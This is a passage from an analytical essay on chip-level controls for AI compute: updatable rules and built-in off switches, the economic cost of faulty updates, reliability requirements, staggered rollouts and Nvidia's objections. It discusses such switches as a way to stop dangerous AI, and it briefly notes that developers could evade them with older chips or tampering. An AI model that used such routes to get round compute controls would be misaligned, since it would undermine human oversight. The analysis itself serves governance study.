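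Damage need not grow with use. It also depends heavily on Nvidia's share of the world's compute, because losses rise faster than the share of chips that fail. If Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 40%, a fault in all its chips would cut output by 5.4% instead of 17% in the 5% case. Rival chips would provide this protection only if they did not run the same rule-checking code.

Models that need less computation also help, because the surviving chips can answer more requests. So far, companies have used such efficiency gains to do more with AI, not to leave chips idle. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, a sign that spare capacity was scarce. Owners have little reason to keep chips idle for a rare emergency when customers are waiting for them.

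Open-weight models on local machines, mentioned earlier as a backup for banks, should keep working despite a faulty rule if the rule applies only to data-centre chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes covering only the most powerful AI chips, which would exempt ordinary computers. Organisations would still have to install and test their local models beforehand.

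Practising without AI is valuable, but it can reduce output more than the stoppage it prepares for. If people get 27% less done without AI, as in the earlier estimate for Italian developers, one AI-free day a month would lose 3.2 days' output a year, while a 3-day stoppage would lose 0.8 days' output. So it makes little sense for every office to practise monthly. Monthly practice is much easier to justify for emergency doctors and for the engineers who would repair the chips, because their mistakes or delays harm many other people.

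### How reliable updatable rules would have to be

The expected loss from faulty updates is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it does. If the damage grows tenfold, the probability has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected loss the same. For example, the upper estimate of lasting damage from a 3-day stoppage is $11 billion. If an accident that costly has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $11 million a year. If the same accident cost $110 billion, the chance would have to fall to 1 in 10,000.

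The more often chips are updated, the more reliable each update must be. In the talk *flexHEG*, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad suggested that chips might accept new rules as often as every 10 minutes, so that governments could respond quickly to an AI emergency. That would allow up to 52,560 updates a year. Keeping the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 would then require a failure rate of about 1 in 53 million per update, compared with 1 in 12,000 for monthly updates. Most of the 10-minute messages would presumably repeat the existing rules, which should be much safer than changing them.

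A record of successful updates can't establish such low failure rates in time. After n updates without an accident, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 successful updates, or 2,500 years of monthly ones. Davidad has more confidence in formal verification, a mathematical proof that software does what its specification requires. Engineers have already built small systems this way, and AI should make the method cheaper. But a proof can't detect a mistake in the specification, so if officials approve a limit in the wrong unit, the verified software will still enforce it.

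Extra hardware can make accidents either more or less likely. Aarne and Petrie describe a design for countries that don't trust each other, in which two rival blocs each supply a processor and the chip locks down if the two outputs differ. This makes it harder for either bloc to cheat. But if each processor has a 1% chance of a serious bug, the chance that at least one has such a bug is about 2%. With three processors and a majority vote, at least two would have to fail, and the chance of that would be 0.03%. That figure assumes their bugs are unrelated, which may not be true when all three follow the same specification.

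Staggering updates, already suggested as a way to protect electricity grids, is probably easier than making every update almost perfect. If operators installed each update on half of the affected chips first, a bad one would stop 30% of the world's compute instead of 60%. In the 5% case, the loss of output would fall from 17% to 3%. Starting with 1% of the chips would be even better. Staggering conflicts with Davidad's 10-minute emergency updates, which leave no time to see whether the first chips keep working. Officials could stagger ordinary updates and keep the fast channel for a few emergency rules that engineers have tested in advance.

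### The dispute over built-in off switches

Nvidia opposes off switches in its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post that such a switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control and would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. He accepted software tools that customers choose to use, such as those for monitoring and fixing their systems. Nvidia also had commercial reasons for its position. Chinese regulators had just questioned it about possible back doors, and customers in China might have bought other chips.

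The objection applies to accidents as well as attacks, because any mechanism that can stop millions of chips can also be triggered by mistake. Some of the danger would remain without an off switch, since Nvidia's chips already share firmware and drivers, and a bad update to those could also disable many of them.

Proponents answer that they don't want a secret switch. In Davidad's specification, the chip must never help anyone spy on its owner or alter the owner's data, whatever updates it receives. It may block computations only under rules the owner can know about. Updates could also permanently rule out certain restrictions, so governments could promise never to block particular kinds of work. These guarantees address much of Nvidia's complaint about hidden control, but they offer less protection against accidents, because a faulty rule can stop the chip from running even if the owner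 has read the rule.

The main argument for the mechanism is that it could stop dangerous AI. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $180 billion, the upper estimate for 30 days. The expected cost is $1.8 billion a year. If an AI disaster would cost a year of world output, or $120 trillion, the mechanism breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by 1 in 67,000. If AI compute were 5% of costs, accidents would do about seven times as much damage, and the mechanism would need to reduce that chance by about 1 in 9,000.

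People who take AI disasters seriously will find either number easy to accept if the mechanism works. Sceptics can reply that it might not work, because dangerous developers could use older chips without the rules or tamper with new ones. The 1% also leaves out attackers who stop the chips deliberately. The disagreement is therefore more about how likely a disaster is and whether the switch would prevent it than about the harm from accidents.

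Dependence also makes an off switch harder to use. A deliberate halt would cost roughly as much as an accidental one, except for any losses that advance warning prevented. If stopping 60% of the world's compute for 3 days cost $165 billion, officials would hesitate to do it on early evidence of danger, which is likely to be uncertain. A rule that stopped only the largest training runs would cost much less to use. It would also do less harm if someone triggered it by mistake, as long as the chips could reliably distinguish a training run from a hospital's requests.
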